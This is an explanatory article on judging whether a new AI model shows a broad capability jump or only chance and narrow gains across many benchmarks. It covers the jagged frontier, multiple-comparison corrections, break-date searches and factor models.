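# Telling a broad jump in AI capability from chance and narrow jumps across many uneven metrics

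## What counts as a jump, and why AI progress is uneven

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving each new system the same tests as its predecessors. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others estimate a quantity, such as the length of task that a system can finish on its own. Hundreds of these tests now exist, and scores on them improve at different speeds. A new model's scores may rise sharply on a few tests, slightly on many and hardly at all on the rest. People often disagree about whether AI has jumped, partly because they are looking at different tests.

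In Sequoia Capital's talk *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, said that in December 2025 coding agents began to return large pieces of working code that he no longer had to correct. He urged people who knew AI mainly as a chatbot to look again. Those people had little reason to notice the change, because measurable gains have been larger in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting, which have no clean metric, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Karpathy and the chatbot users could both be right about the tasks they had tried. The dispute is over whether AI improved broadly in December or only at programming.

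### How to measure a jump

A metric is any repeated measurement of what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark score or a task-length estimate. Its trend is the line or curve that best fits its past scores, and extending the trend gives a forecast for the next score. The surprise of a new score is its distance from the forecast, divided by the metric's typical forecast error. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark, scores rise 10 points a year and forecasts are usually off by 4 points. Six months after a score of 50, the forecast is 55. If a new model scores 65, the surprise is (65 − 55) / 4 = 2.5.

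A jump is a surprise on one metric that exceeds a stated cut-off. With a cut-off of 2, the made-up benchmark's score of 65 is a jump. If its forecasts had usually missed by 12 points, the same score would be a surprise of only 0.8, well below the cut-off.

A narrow jump affects only one metric or one family of related metrics, such as three tests of competition mathematics. A broad jump is an unusually large upward shift that occurs at the same time in metrics from many unrelated domains. Because most metrics rise most of the time, simultaneous improvement across domains counts as a broad jump only if it is larger than usual.

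Surprise measures how unexpected a score is, not how much progress it represents. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted a measure of progress that would work for both cotton gins and ship sizes. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the number of years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 200 / 2 = 100 years of progress at the previous rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years. The made-up benchmark gained 15 points, or a year and a half of progress, in half a year, so its jump is one year.

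The unit makes jumps comparable across metrics with different scales, but it depends heavily on which trend a researcher chooses. If the same metric had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year from its level of 600, the jump to 800 would equal about 81 years of progress instead of 95. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly showed something else, and it accepted a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

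A count of years also ignores noise. The made-up benchmark jumps by one year whether its forecasts usually miss by 4 points or by 12. AI Impacts handled this by judgement, with a researcher labelling a leap "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend. It called a leap of ten years substantial and one of a hundred years large, in a collection of cases its researchers had deliberately chosen as likely jumps. Few AI benchmarks have existed for ten years, so years as a unit carry over to AI much better than these cut-offs do.

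### The jagged frontier

Uneven ability became a research subject in its own right with Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In a preregistered field experiment, whose plan they fixed before collecting data, they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors, to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

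GPT-4 helped consultants a great deal on 18 subtasks involved in devising a product and bringing it to market. Ethan Mollick, a member of the research team, reported in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. Other consultants received a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that 84.5% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average loss of 19 percentage points.

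Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this pattern the jagged technological frontier, in which AI improves work on some tasks and worsens it on others that look about as difficult, even within one workflow. Their experiment is good evidence that such a boundary existed for GPT-4. It provides little evidence of how often workers would run into it, because the researchers designed the business case so that the model would fail. The experiment also measured people using AI, so part of the loss may come from consultants who trusted a wrong answer. The exact boundary in 2023 is now out of date.

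Karpathy arrived at a similar phrase by watching models fail on their own. On 25 July 2024 he posted on X that he had come up with "jagged intelligence" to describe how leading language models solve complex mathematical problems but also "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. In the mailing-list thread *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, which reproduces the post, Mollick replies three minutes later that his team had written a paper on this the year before.

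Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turned the idea into mathematics. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a continuous but very rough random path, so neighbouring tasks have related answers and distant tasks may not. The AI system has the right answer only at scattered points. Between two such points, a and b, it interpolates, and the variance of its error at a task x is

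(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap, so wide gaps lead to large errors.

Gans compares the system to a bridge on pylons whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users meet the system's weak regions more often than a simple average over gaps implies. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans argues that scaling up a model likewise raises its general reliability but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged.

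The bridge also illustrates the two kinds of jump. A narrow jump is like adding one pylon in the middle of a single 8-metre span, which halves the average error variance on that span and leaves the rest of the bridge unchanged. A broad jump is like doubling the pylons along the whole bridge, which halves the variance everywhere. Gans chose his assumptions to make the algebra easy and does not claim to describe the engineering of any real system, so the model is best treated as an illustration of how unevenness can survive general improvement. It does not explain why some gaps are wide to begin with.

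### Why some abilities leap and others lag

AI progress is uneven partly because one training method needs checkable answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Karpathy called this the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Karpathy's *Verifiability*, it works only if the model can start afresh, make a great many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. Code and mathematics meet these conditions, but strategic advice and creative writing mostly do not, so progress there depends on whatever carries over from other training.

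A company that adds many automatically marked mathematics problems to its training can raise its next model's mathematics scores without improving the model's business advice. Benchmarks also need a reliable way to mark answers, so the tasks that are easiest to measure overlap with those that are easiest to train. Five simultaneous jumps on mathematics and coding tests may therefore have a single cause.

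Training can teach a network little beyond what its target requires, as a small experiment illustrates. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small neural networks on an artificial game. Each round showed a board of four records, each of which put a number into one of five slots, and the network had to predict the category of the next board. The network was not given the slot totals, and only the total in slot 1 mattered for the prediction. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot-1 total from the network's internal state with 97–98% accuracy, but the totals of the other four slots with only 5–10%. The network's predictions were also uneven. Their average error was tiny, but on test sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the predicted probabilities were wrong by as much as 0.25. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave in the same way.

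The choice of training data can do the same to one skill. Karpathy's example is chess, at which OpenAI's GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he attributed the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add, and said he had seen this somewhere on the internet. Many people had taken the improvement for general progress. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, partly confirms his account. It states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as move sequences, and only games between players rated at least 1800, the level of a strong club player.

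This establishes that the data was there, but not how much of the improvement it caused. The appendix reports that among OpenAI's own models, which had seen chess games in pretraining, the larger ones solved more chess puzzles without any further training, so size evidently mattered too. But Willison (2024) observed that no model from another company had yet shown any talent for chess, and he also credited OpenAI's data. If general ability were the main cause, rival models of similar strength should have been good at chess too. Most likely, the data made the skill possible and scale improved it, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each contributed.

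Commercial priorities shape both the rewards and the data. Companies build more training environments for skills that are worth more, and Karpathy suspects that many checkable tasks never made it into training because few customers would pay for them. He sums up the pattern as "verifiable" plus "labs care". Karpathy (2026) gives a longer version in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, in text that a language model drafted and he read through. There, a spike in capability is roughly verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. This is a rule of thumb with no units or fitted values, but because the factors are multiplied, the spike disappears if any one of them is near zero, however high the others are.

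A company that decides to sell coding agents can sharply improve its model's coding benchmark scores without similar gains in the model's other scores or in its competitors' coding scores. Karpathy's favourite example of a remaining weakness is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. In the spring of 2026, he said, leading models that could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines still recommended walking.

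### Two ways to misread a new model

One error is to mistake a narrow jump for a general one. People who saw GPT-4's chess ability as a sign of general progress may have made this error, and anyone who then forecast equal jumps in law or medicine would have been relying on one company's decision about its training data. Jumps on more metrics are better evidence of broad progress only if the metrics are unrelated. Large gains on six coding tests are much closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

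The opposite error is to dismiss a general jump as noise, or as the product of training for the tests. Jaggedness makes this easy, since there is always some task the new model still does badly. On Gans's bridge, the longest spans remain the longest after every span has halved, so a critic can always point to them. The car-wash mistake is therefore weak evidence against a broad jump, just as the chess gain was weak evidence for one. Even a careful observer can miss a broad jump by looking at metrics one at a time. Composite indices, which merge many benchmarks into one score, are partly meant to solve this problem. If thirty unrelated metrics all come in one usual forecast error above trend at the same release, none of them counts as a jump with a cut-off of 2, but they would hardly ever all land that far above trend by luck.

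## How many jumps chance produces when many metrics are watched

A metric can jump by chance when nothing about AI has changed. Forecasts miss in both directions, and a cut-off sets how large an upward miss must be to count as a jump. The cut-off's false-alarm rate is the probability that a score lands above it when the metric is still following its old trend with the usual noise. If forecast errors are normally distributed, a cut-off of 2.33 standard deviations above the forecast has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a cut-off of 2 has a rate of 2.3%.

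A 1% false alarm rate is strict enough for a single metric, but someone who checks 200 metrics at a model release should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false jumps. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 metrics stay below the cut-off is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one false jump is about 87%. With 69 metrics, it is about 50%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

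A year with six major releases brings 12 false jumps on average. About 5% of releases have five or more, so roughly once every three years an ordinary model would jump on at least five metrics by chance. This assumes the metrics' errors are independent, but AI metrics share causes. When their errors move together, the average stays at 2 per release, but most releases have few or no false jumps and an occasional release has many.

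### Short records

The cut-off of 2.33 also assumes that the trend and its usual error are known exactly. For most AI benchmarks, both have to be estimated from a handful of scores.

Suppose a benchmark has eight earlier scores. Fitting a straight line to them means estimating a height and a slope, which leaves 8 − 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information about the noise. With so few, the estimate of the noise is sometimes much too small, which makes an ordinary miss look large. The surprise therefore follows Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With 6 degrees of freedom, it exceeds 2.33 about 3% of the time. If all 200 metrics had records this short, about six would show false jumps at each release, or about 35 in a year. A 1% false-alarm rate would need a cut-off of 3.14.

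There is another trap in the forecast error itself. It is tempting to measure how far the old scores scatter around the fitted line and to use that as the error of the forecast. The scatter is too small, because the fitting procedure put the line as close as possible to those particular scores, and the new score played no part in the fit. A small mistake in the slope also grows as the line extends into the future. For a straight line, the correct forecast error is

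s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S)

where s is the scatter, n the number of earlier scores, x₀ the date of the new score, x̄ the average date of the earlier ones, and S the sum of the squared distances of the earlier dates from that average. Under the root, the 1 stands for noise in the new score, 1/n for doubt about the height of the line, and the last term for doubt about its slope. With eight evenly spaced scores and a forecast one step ahead, the terms are 1 + 0.125 + 0.48 = 1.61, and the root is 1.27. The forecast error is 27% wider than the scatter.

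That is enough to change whether a score counts as a jump. The made-up benchmark that scored 65 against a forecast of 55 had a surprise of 2.5, because its forecasts usually missed by 4 points. If the 4 points had instead been the scatter of eight earlier scores, the forecast error would be 5.1 points and the surprise 1.97, just short of a cut-off of 2. Someone who divided by the scatter on all 200 metrics and kept the cut-off of 2.33 would get false jumps on nearly 6% of them, about twelve at every release.

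A more reliable way to estimate forecast error is to test the trend on past scores. For each score with enough history behind it, an analyst fits the trend to only the earlier scores, predicts the score, and records the miss. The typical size of these misses includes the error from fitting a straight line to a trend that isn't straight.

### Three corrections

The standard corrections use each metric's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a surprise at least as large as the observed one. The table lists invented p-values for six of the ten metrics a release was tested on, smallest first. The other four have p-values between 0.21 and 0.83, and none of the procedures would flag them.

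| Rank | Metric | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Mathematics | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Legal reasoning | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Translation | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Chart reading | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Medical exams | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

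Without any correction, five metrics fall below the customary 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of metrics, so the threshold for each metric is 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. Only coding meets it, and mathematics misses it by 0.0002. This stricter threshold keeps the chance of even one false jump in the whole set to at most 5%, however the metrics are correlated.

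Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many metrics. It tests them in order from the smallest p-value, dividing 0.05 by the number of metrics remaining, so the cut-offs are 0.05 / 10, 0.05 / 9, 0.05 / 8 and so on. It stops at the first failure. Coding and mathematics pass. Legal reasoning fails because its p-value of 0.016 is above its cut-off of 0.0063, so every metric below it in the table fails too.

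The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false jumps among the metrics it flags. The cut-off for the metric at rank r is r × 0.05 / 10. The procedure finds the lowest row in the table that passes and flags that metric and every metric above it. Chart reading fails because 0.031 is above its cut-off of 0.025, but translation passes because 0.019 is below its cut-off of 0.020. So the procedure flags four metrics, including legal reasoning, which failed its own cut-off. Over many releases, the share of false jumps in each list will average no more than 5% if the metrics are independent or positively related in a certain technical sense. A stricter version keeps this limit under any correlation, but with 200 metrics it makes every cut-off 5.9 times smaller.

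Each correction causes more real jumps to be missed, and with 200 metrics the loss is large. The Bonferroni cut-off falls to p = 0.00025, which corresponds to a surprise of 3.5. If a metric has really shifted upward by three forecast errors, the uncorrected cut-off of 2.33 catches the shift 75% of the time, and the corrected one only 32% of the time. With eight earlier scores, detecting a jump is nearly hopeless, because the t-distribution puts the Bonferroni cut-off at 6.8. The made-up benchmark, with its forecast error of 5.1 points, would have to beat its forecast by 34 points.

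Holm's procedure hardly helps with this many metrics. After 20 metrics have passed, its cut-off has risen only from 0.00025 to 0.00028, while the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for the 21st metric is 0.00525.

Bonferroni or Holm suits cases where a single reported jump would trigger something expensive, such as a company delaying a release. Holm is better unless the cut-off has to be public before the scores come in, because Bonferroni's is known in advance and Holm's depends on the other p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where an evaluation team will rerun every flagged metric anyway and can tolerate a few false leads.

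Screening lists are a poor guide to breadth, though. Suppose a developer has trained hard on code, and scores on 20 coding tests jump because the model really improved. Those jumps loosen the cut-off for every other test, so a law benchmark with a p-value of 0.005 by chance joins the list, although it would have failed without the coding tests. The guarantee still holds, since one false entry in 21 is under 5%. But that false entry is the list's only evidence that the model improved at anything except code.

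All three procedures also miss a broad jump that is small on every metric. If each of 200 metrics moved up by one forecast error at the same release, Bonferroni would flag one or two of them on average. Detecting such a jump requires a test that pools the metrics.

Each guarantee covers only the comparisons included in its calculation. A guarantee against false jumps over a year of six releases has to cover 1,200 comparisons, which raises the Bonferroni cut-off from 3.5 to 3.9.

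### Comparisons nobody counts

Counting 200 metrics is easy. Analysts also make comparisons without noticing, by looking at the data before they decide what to test.

Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They search for new particles by looking for bumps in a histogram of masses, often without a theory that predicts where a bump should be. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) distinguishes a local p-value, calculated at the most striking mass, from a global one, which is the probability, if there is no new particle, of an excess at least as significant anywhere in the range. The global p-value divided by the local one is the trial factor. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), trial factors in physics typically run from about 10 to 100 or higher, and one search for gamma-ray lines from galaxy clusters had a factor of around 300.

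The same calculation works for benchmarks. With 200 independent metrics, a smallest local p-value of 0.01 becomes a global p-value of 0.87, so the trial factor is 87. A smallest local p-value of 0.0001 becomes a global p-value of 0.0198, so the trial factor is 198.

The trial factor depends on what counts as "elsewhere", meaning the other places a chance jump could have appeared. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) gives the example of a graduate student who finds a bump and need only consider other masses in the same histogram, or perhaps the other histograms in the same analysis. The head of CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, might worry about a false discovery in any CERN experiment. The paper recommends stating the definition of "elsewhere" along with the p-value. For AI, the maker of one benchmark can fairly count only the models tested on it. An organisation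 that tracks 200 metrics has to count all 200, and a journalist who writes about whichever benchmark jumped this month is choosing from the whole field. Time adds further comparisons, because an excess can appear at any point while data accumulate. Physicists call this the "look-elsewhen" effect, and it also applies to anyone who checks the charts after every release.

*Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) describes how physicists can estimate a global p-value by simulating many experiments that contain only background and recording the largest signal-like fluctuation in each. The paper also proposes a faster approximation, but for AI metrics the full simulation is practical, and it can reproduce nearly any search an analyst has carried out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has used simulated data to estimate how often its composite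 index raises false alarms.

### Choosing the break date

People often claim that AI progress sped up at a certain date. The usual check is the Chow test, which asks whether two separate trend lines, one before the breakpoint and one after, fit much better than a single line. It computes

F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4))

where R₁ is the sum of squared misses around the single line, R₂ the same sum around the two lines, and n the number of scores. Two lines have two more parameters than one, hence the 2, and four parameters in all, hence n − 4. A large F favours a break.

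The textbook cut-offs for F are valid when the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. In practice, people see a bend in the chart and test for a break there, which amounts to testing every date and reporting the best result. The analyst can account for this search by computing F at every candidate date and comparing the largest value with a cut-off made for the largest F. In long records, the 5% cut-off is about 3.0 for a fixed date and, in standard tables, about 5.9 for a search over the middle 70% of the record. Those tables assume long records, and their theory does not cover data that trend over time, so they are a rough guide at best for a benchmark with a dozen or two models.

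Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, dealt with this by generating their own cut-offs. Their benchmark measures what they call experimental research taste. The model under test designs experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked under the same rules to provide a baseline. Each set of runs yields two metrics. The compute multiplier is the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of time.

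Jaffe and Sherburn fitted lines to the logarithm of each metric against release date for 17 frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. They tried a break at every release that left at least three models on each side, about a dozen dates. They then used a bootstrap, resampling the residuals from a single straight line to create 3,000 artificial histories with no break, and ran the whole search on each one. The p-value is the share of those histories in which the search found an F-statistic at least as large as the one from the real data.

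For the compute multiplier, the largest F was 26.5, at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand artificial histories reached that value. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and has doubled every 3.0 months since, so progress after the break was about 4.7 times as fast as before it (the slope ratio). The performance multiplier's largest F was also at 11 December, but it was only 7.2, a value that 12% of the artificial histories reached. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for it, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

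For 17 models and a break date fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. Correcting for having searched for the date raised the p-value to 0.12, a trial factor of about 15. Without the correction, the benchmark would have shown a break in both metrics.

Searching for the break date also makes the new rate of progress less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks, and the runs within tasks, another 1,000 times and chose the break date again each time. It fell on 11 December in only 48% of the resamplings. The most common alternative, at 20%, was the release date of GPT-5.4. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date can vary, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if it were fixed.

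The break in the compute multiplier is therefore good evidence of a real change, though the resampling treats each model's miss as unrelated to the next one's. If successive models tend to miss on the same side, as models from one company might, a smooth record can bend by chance more often than it does in the artificial histories. The F value of 26.5 is large enough to leave a wide margin for this.

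It is less clear that the change was broad. Improvement in the final quality of the research did not speed up, even though it was measured on the same runs. The trend in the compute multiplier also broke at GPT-5.2 when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted it against the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks, rather than time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 after it. This skill therefore sped up relative to general capability, as we would expect from a narrow change. December 2025 is also when Karpathy noticed that coding agents had improved, but the benchmark gives every model the same coder, which is meant to exclude the effect of better coding.

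### Choosing the scale

A jump is a departure from a trend, so identifying one depends on the shape assumed for the trend. Suppose a benchmark's yearly scores are 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and the next year's model scores 99%. Measured in points, yearly gains have shrunk from 20 to 10 to 5, so a gain of 4 does not stand out. Measured by errors, the rate has halved every year, from 40% to 5%, and a fall to 1% is 2.3 halvings in a single year. Analysts can defend either measure, and so can disagree about whether the new score is a jump.

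In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), the number of jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 depends on the curve used as the trend. Against linear or exponential trends, tonnage shows eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years of progress, and displacement shows six. Against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it is vertical, neither shows any. The SS Great Eastern, a civilian steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship (Grace, 2020). It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

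Fitting a hyperbola does not show that the seventeen jumps were false. AI Impacts' researchers could fit it only because they had the whole record, and a curve chosen afterwards can hide a real jump as easily as a badly chosen line can create a false one. For land-speed records, changing the trend increased the number of jumps. AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps against a single linear trend, but four after splitting the record into several linear trends.

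*On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter* (2011) treats choices like these as the root of the look-elsewhere effect. If a dataset is divided into 10,000 small bins, some bin will be far from its expected value by chance. A test designed afterwards for that bin alone will give a tiny p-value, but the analyst would have designed a different test if another bin had stood out. False alarms increase with the number of tests the analyst would have been willing to run, so "look in different ways effect" might be a better name. By that standard, an AI analyst who would have accepted a jump in raw points, in error rates or in years of progress has three tests per metric, even if only one is published. The three tests overlap heavily, so they produce more false alarms than one test would, but fewer than three times as many.

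### Choosing what to publicise

Developers decide which scores go into a launch announcement. Suppose a company runs an ordinary model on 200 metrics and publishes the ten with the largest surprises. Those ten would average a surprise of about 2, and four or five of them would count as jumps at a cut-off of 2. The right divisor for a Bonferroni correction is 200, the number of metrics run. Dividing by the ten published metrics instead gives a cut-off of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, and the chance that at least one of 200 ordinary metrics beats that is 63%, far above the intended 5%. No correction works if the number of unpublished results is unknown.

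AI Impacts' record of technological jumps also had a selection step, which its researchers described openly. They wanted to learn whether AI might advance abruptly, so they looked for past technologies that had. They gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each technology they took up, they looked for data on related metrics. If someone had told them that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, for example, they might have looked at the hooks' strength, their yearly cost, and the number of fish a hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

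The final count covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts applied its usual labels, calling a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress, large if it equaled at least a hundred years, and robust if it was clearly off an established trend.

| | All substantial jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
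| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 jumps came from only 63 events. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, counts as two jumps, one in the speed of passengers and one in the speed of military payloads. Collecting several metrics around each suspected event causes this double counting. Using six coding benchmarks to track one improvement in coding has the same effect.

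Most of the 63 events are also doubtful. Grace, who led the project, found that ten had produced large robust jumps and five had produced smaller robust ones. The other 48 beat the forecast by ten years or more, often by over a hundred, but on trends so unclear that this did not seem remarkable. They resemble the false alarms that short, noisy records produce. Counting every jump of ten years or more would have included all 48.

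The number of jumps also varied with the type of metric. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and they accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends tracked something closer to how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day, and they accounted for two. Six trends are too few to support a general rule.

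Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, AI Impacts calls this a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The bound is also uncertain because some records covered only short periods and may omit jumps outside them.

Nuño Sempere, who had earlier independently investigated jumps in ship size, tried to remove the selection. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden progress. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden jump. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) lists his judgment on each technology. In the aviation entry, for instance, he credits the Wright brothers with a big discontinuity.

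He found that 19 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would prove large and robust under AI Impacts' more thorough method. That gives 4 technologies, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%.

The comparison is rough. AI Impacts counted trends, while Sempere counted whole technologies, each of which could have had several trends. He based his judgments on quick reading and suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. The assumed one third is also very close to AI Impacts' 32%, so the 8% is not fully independent.

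However, a small overlap between the two projects supports it. In the comments under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that eight of the 50 technologies had already gone through the longer investigation. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big. The investigation had confirmed a discontinuity in three of the eight, and all three were large and robust. If three in seven of his 12 big cases held up, about 5 of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, would have had a large and robust jump. Eight cases are too few to settle much, but both estimates are far below 32%.

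## Tests that separate a broad shift from a few narrow jumps

Bonferroni and related corrections can miss a broad jump that is small on every metric, so tests for a broad jump combine the differences between a release's actual and expected scores across all metrics. These tests depend on a model of why metrics move together.

### Three parts of a surprise

The surprise of metric i at a release can be split into three parts:

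surprise = λᵢ × F + D + eᵢ

F is the common factor, an unobserved quantity that moves metrics in every domain at that release. The loading λᵢ is how strongly metric i responds to F. D is a shift shared by all the metrics in one domain, such as every coding benchmark. eᵢ is specific to metric i and includes effects such as luck on a small set of questions. If F is 1, a metric with a loading of 0.8 rises by 0.8 forecast errors, plus D and eᵢ.

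Economists use models like this to follow large sets of data series. *Dynamic Factor Models* describes a simple version, in which a few unobserved factors account for all of the correlation among the series. That is too strict for benchmarks, because after an analyst had removed F, two coding tests would still tend to rise together. *Dynamic Hierarchical Factor Models* (Moench, Ng and Potter, 2009) adds a middle layer, which separates shocks to one block of series from shocks common to all of them. Moench and colleagues applied the model to 447 series, sorted into blocks by when the data come out. For AI metrics, the natural blocks are domains.

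A narrow jump comes from a large D or eᵢ, and a broad jump is an unusually large F. F is almost never exactly zero, because some ordinary releases are slightly better than the trend on nearly every metric and others are slightly worse.

The correlation between surprises on different metrics shows how large these ordinary swings are. If every loading is 1 and every surprise has a variance of 1, the correlation ρ between surprises on two metrics from different domains equals the variance of F. Raw scores can't be used instead, because scores on most benchmarks rise over time and so correlate strongly even when their departures from trend are unrelated.

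### Why counting jumps misleads

Two hypothetical releases are each tested on 200 metrics, and we assume for now that the noise is independent across metrics. In the coding release, 20 coding metrics each shift five forecast errors above their trends, and the other 180 follow their trends. In the broad release, all 200 shift half a forecast error above their trends.

In the narrow release, nearly all of the 20 coding metrics pass the 1% cut-off of 2.33 forecast errors and count as jumps. About 1.8 of the other 180 metrics (180 × 0.01) also pass by chance, for a total of about 22. In the broad release, chance has to add only 1.83 forecast errors for a metric to pass. The probability of that is 3.4%, so about 7 of the 200 metrics count as jumps.

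Counting jumps makes the coding release look three times as impressive, although 180 of its metrics did not improve beyond their trends. At the stricter Bonferroni cut-off of 3.5, the coding release still has about 19 jumps, while the broad release usually has none.

A very loose cut-off reverses the order of the two releases. If both had followed their trends, about 100 of each release's 200 surprises would be above zero. The coding release has about 110 and the broad release about 138. Most of the evidence for a broad shift is in the many metrics that did slightly better than expected, which a list of jumps leaves out.

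### Testing the average surprise

Averaging all the surprises doesn't distinguish the broad release from the coding release without a further check by domain. The average is 0.5 for the broad release and also 20 × 5 / 200 = 0.5 for the coding release. It can show whether the metrics as a whole moved by an unusual amount, but what counts as unusual depends on how much the average varies from one ordinary release to the next.

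Each surprise has a variance of 1. Suppose that every pair of surprises has the same correlation ρ. The sum of N surprises then has a variance made up of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρ, or N + N(N − 1)ρ altogether. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

and its square root is the standard deviation. The table shows what this means for 200 metrics.

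| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average | Size of a 0.5 shift, in standard deviations | Shift needed to pass a 1% cut-off | Effective number of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 0.16 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 3.3 |

If the metrics are independent, an average of 0.5 is overwhelming evidence against chance. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, ordinary releases reach that average 18% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two metrics, more than triples the standard deviation of the average, because 200 metrics form 19,900 pairs.

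The effective number of metrics is the number of independent metrics whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. It equals N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of metrics and ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.3, the average of 200 metrics is as precise as the average of about 3.3 independent ones.

Adding more metrics barely helps. The variance can also be written as ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and only the second term shrinks as N grows. The effective number of metrics therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 at a correlation of 0.05 and 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a suite from 20 to 200 metrics would reduce the standard deviation of the average only from 0.58 to 0.55.

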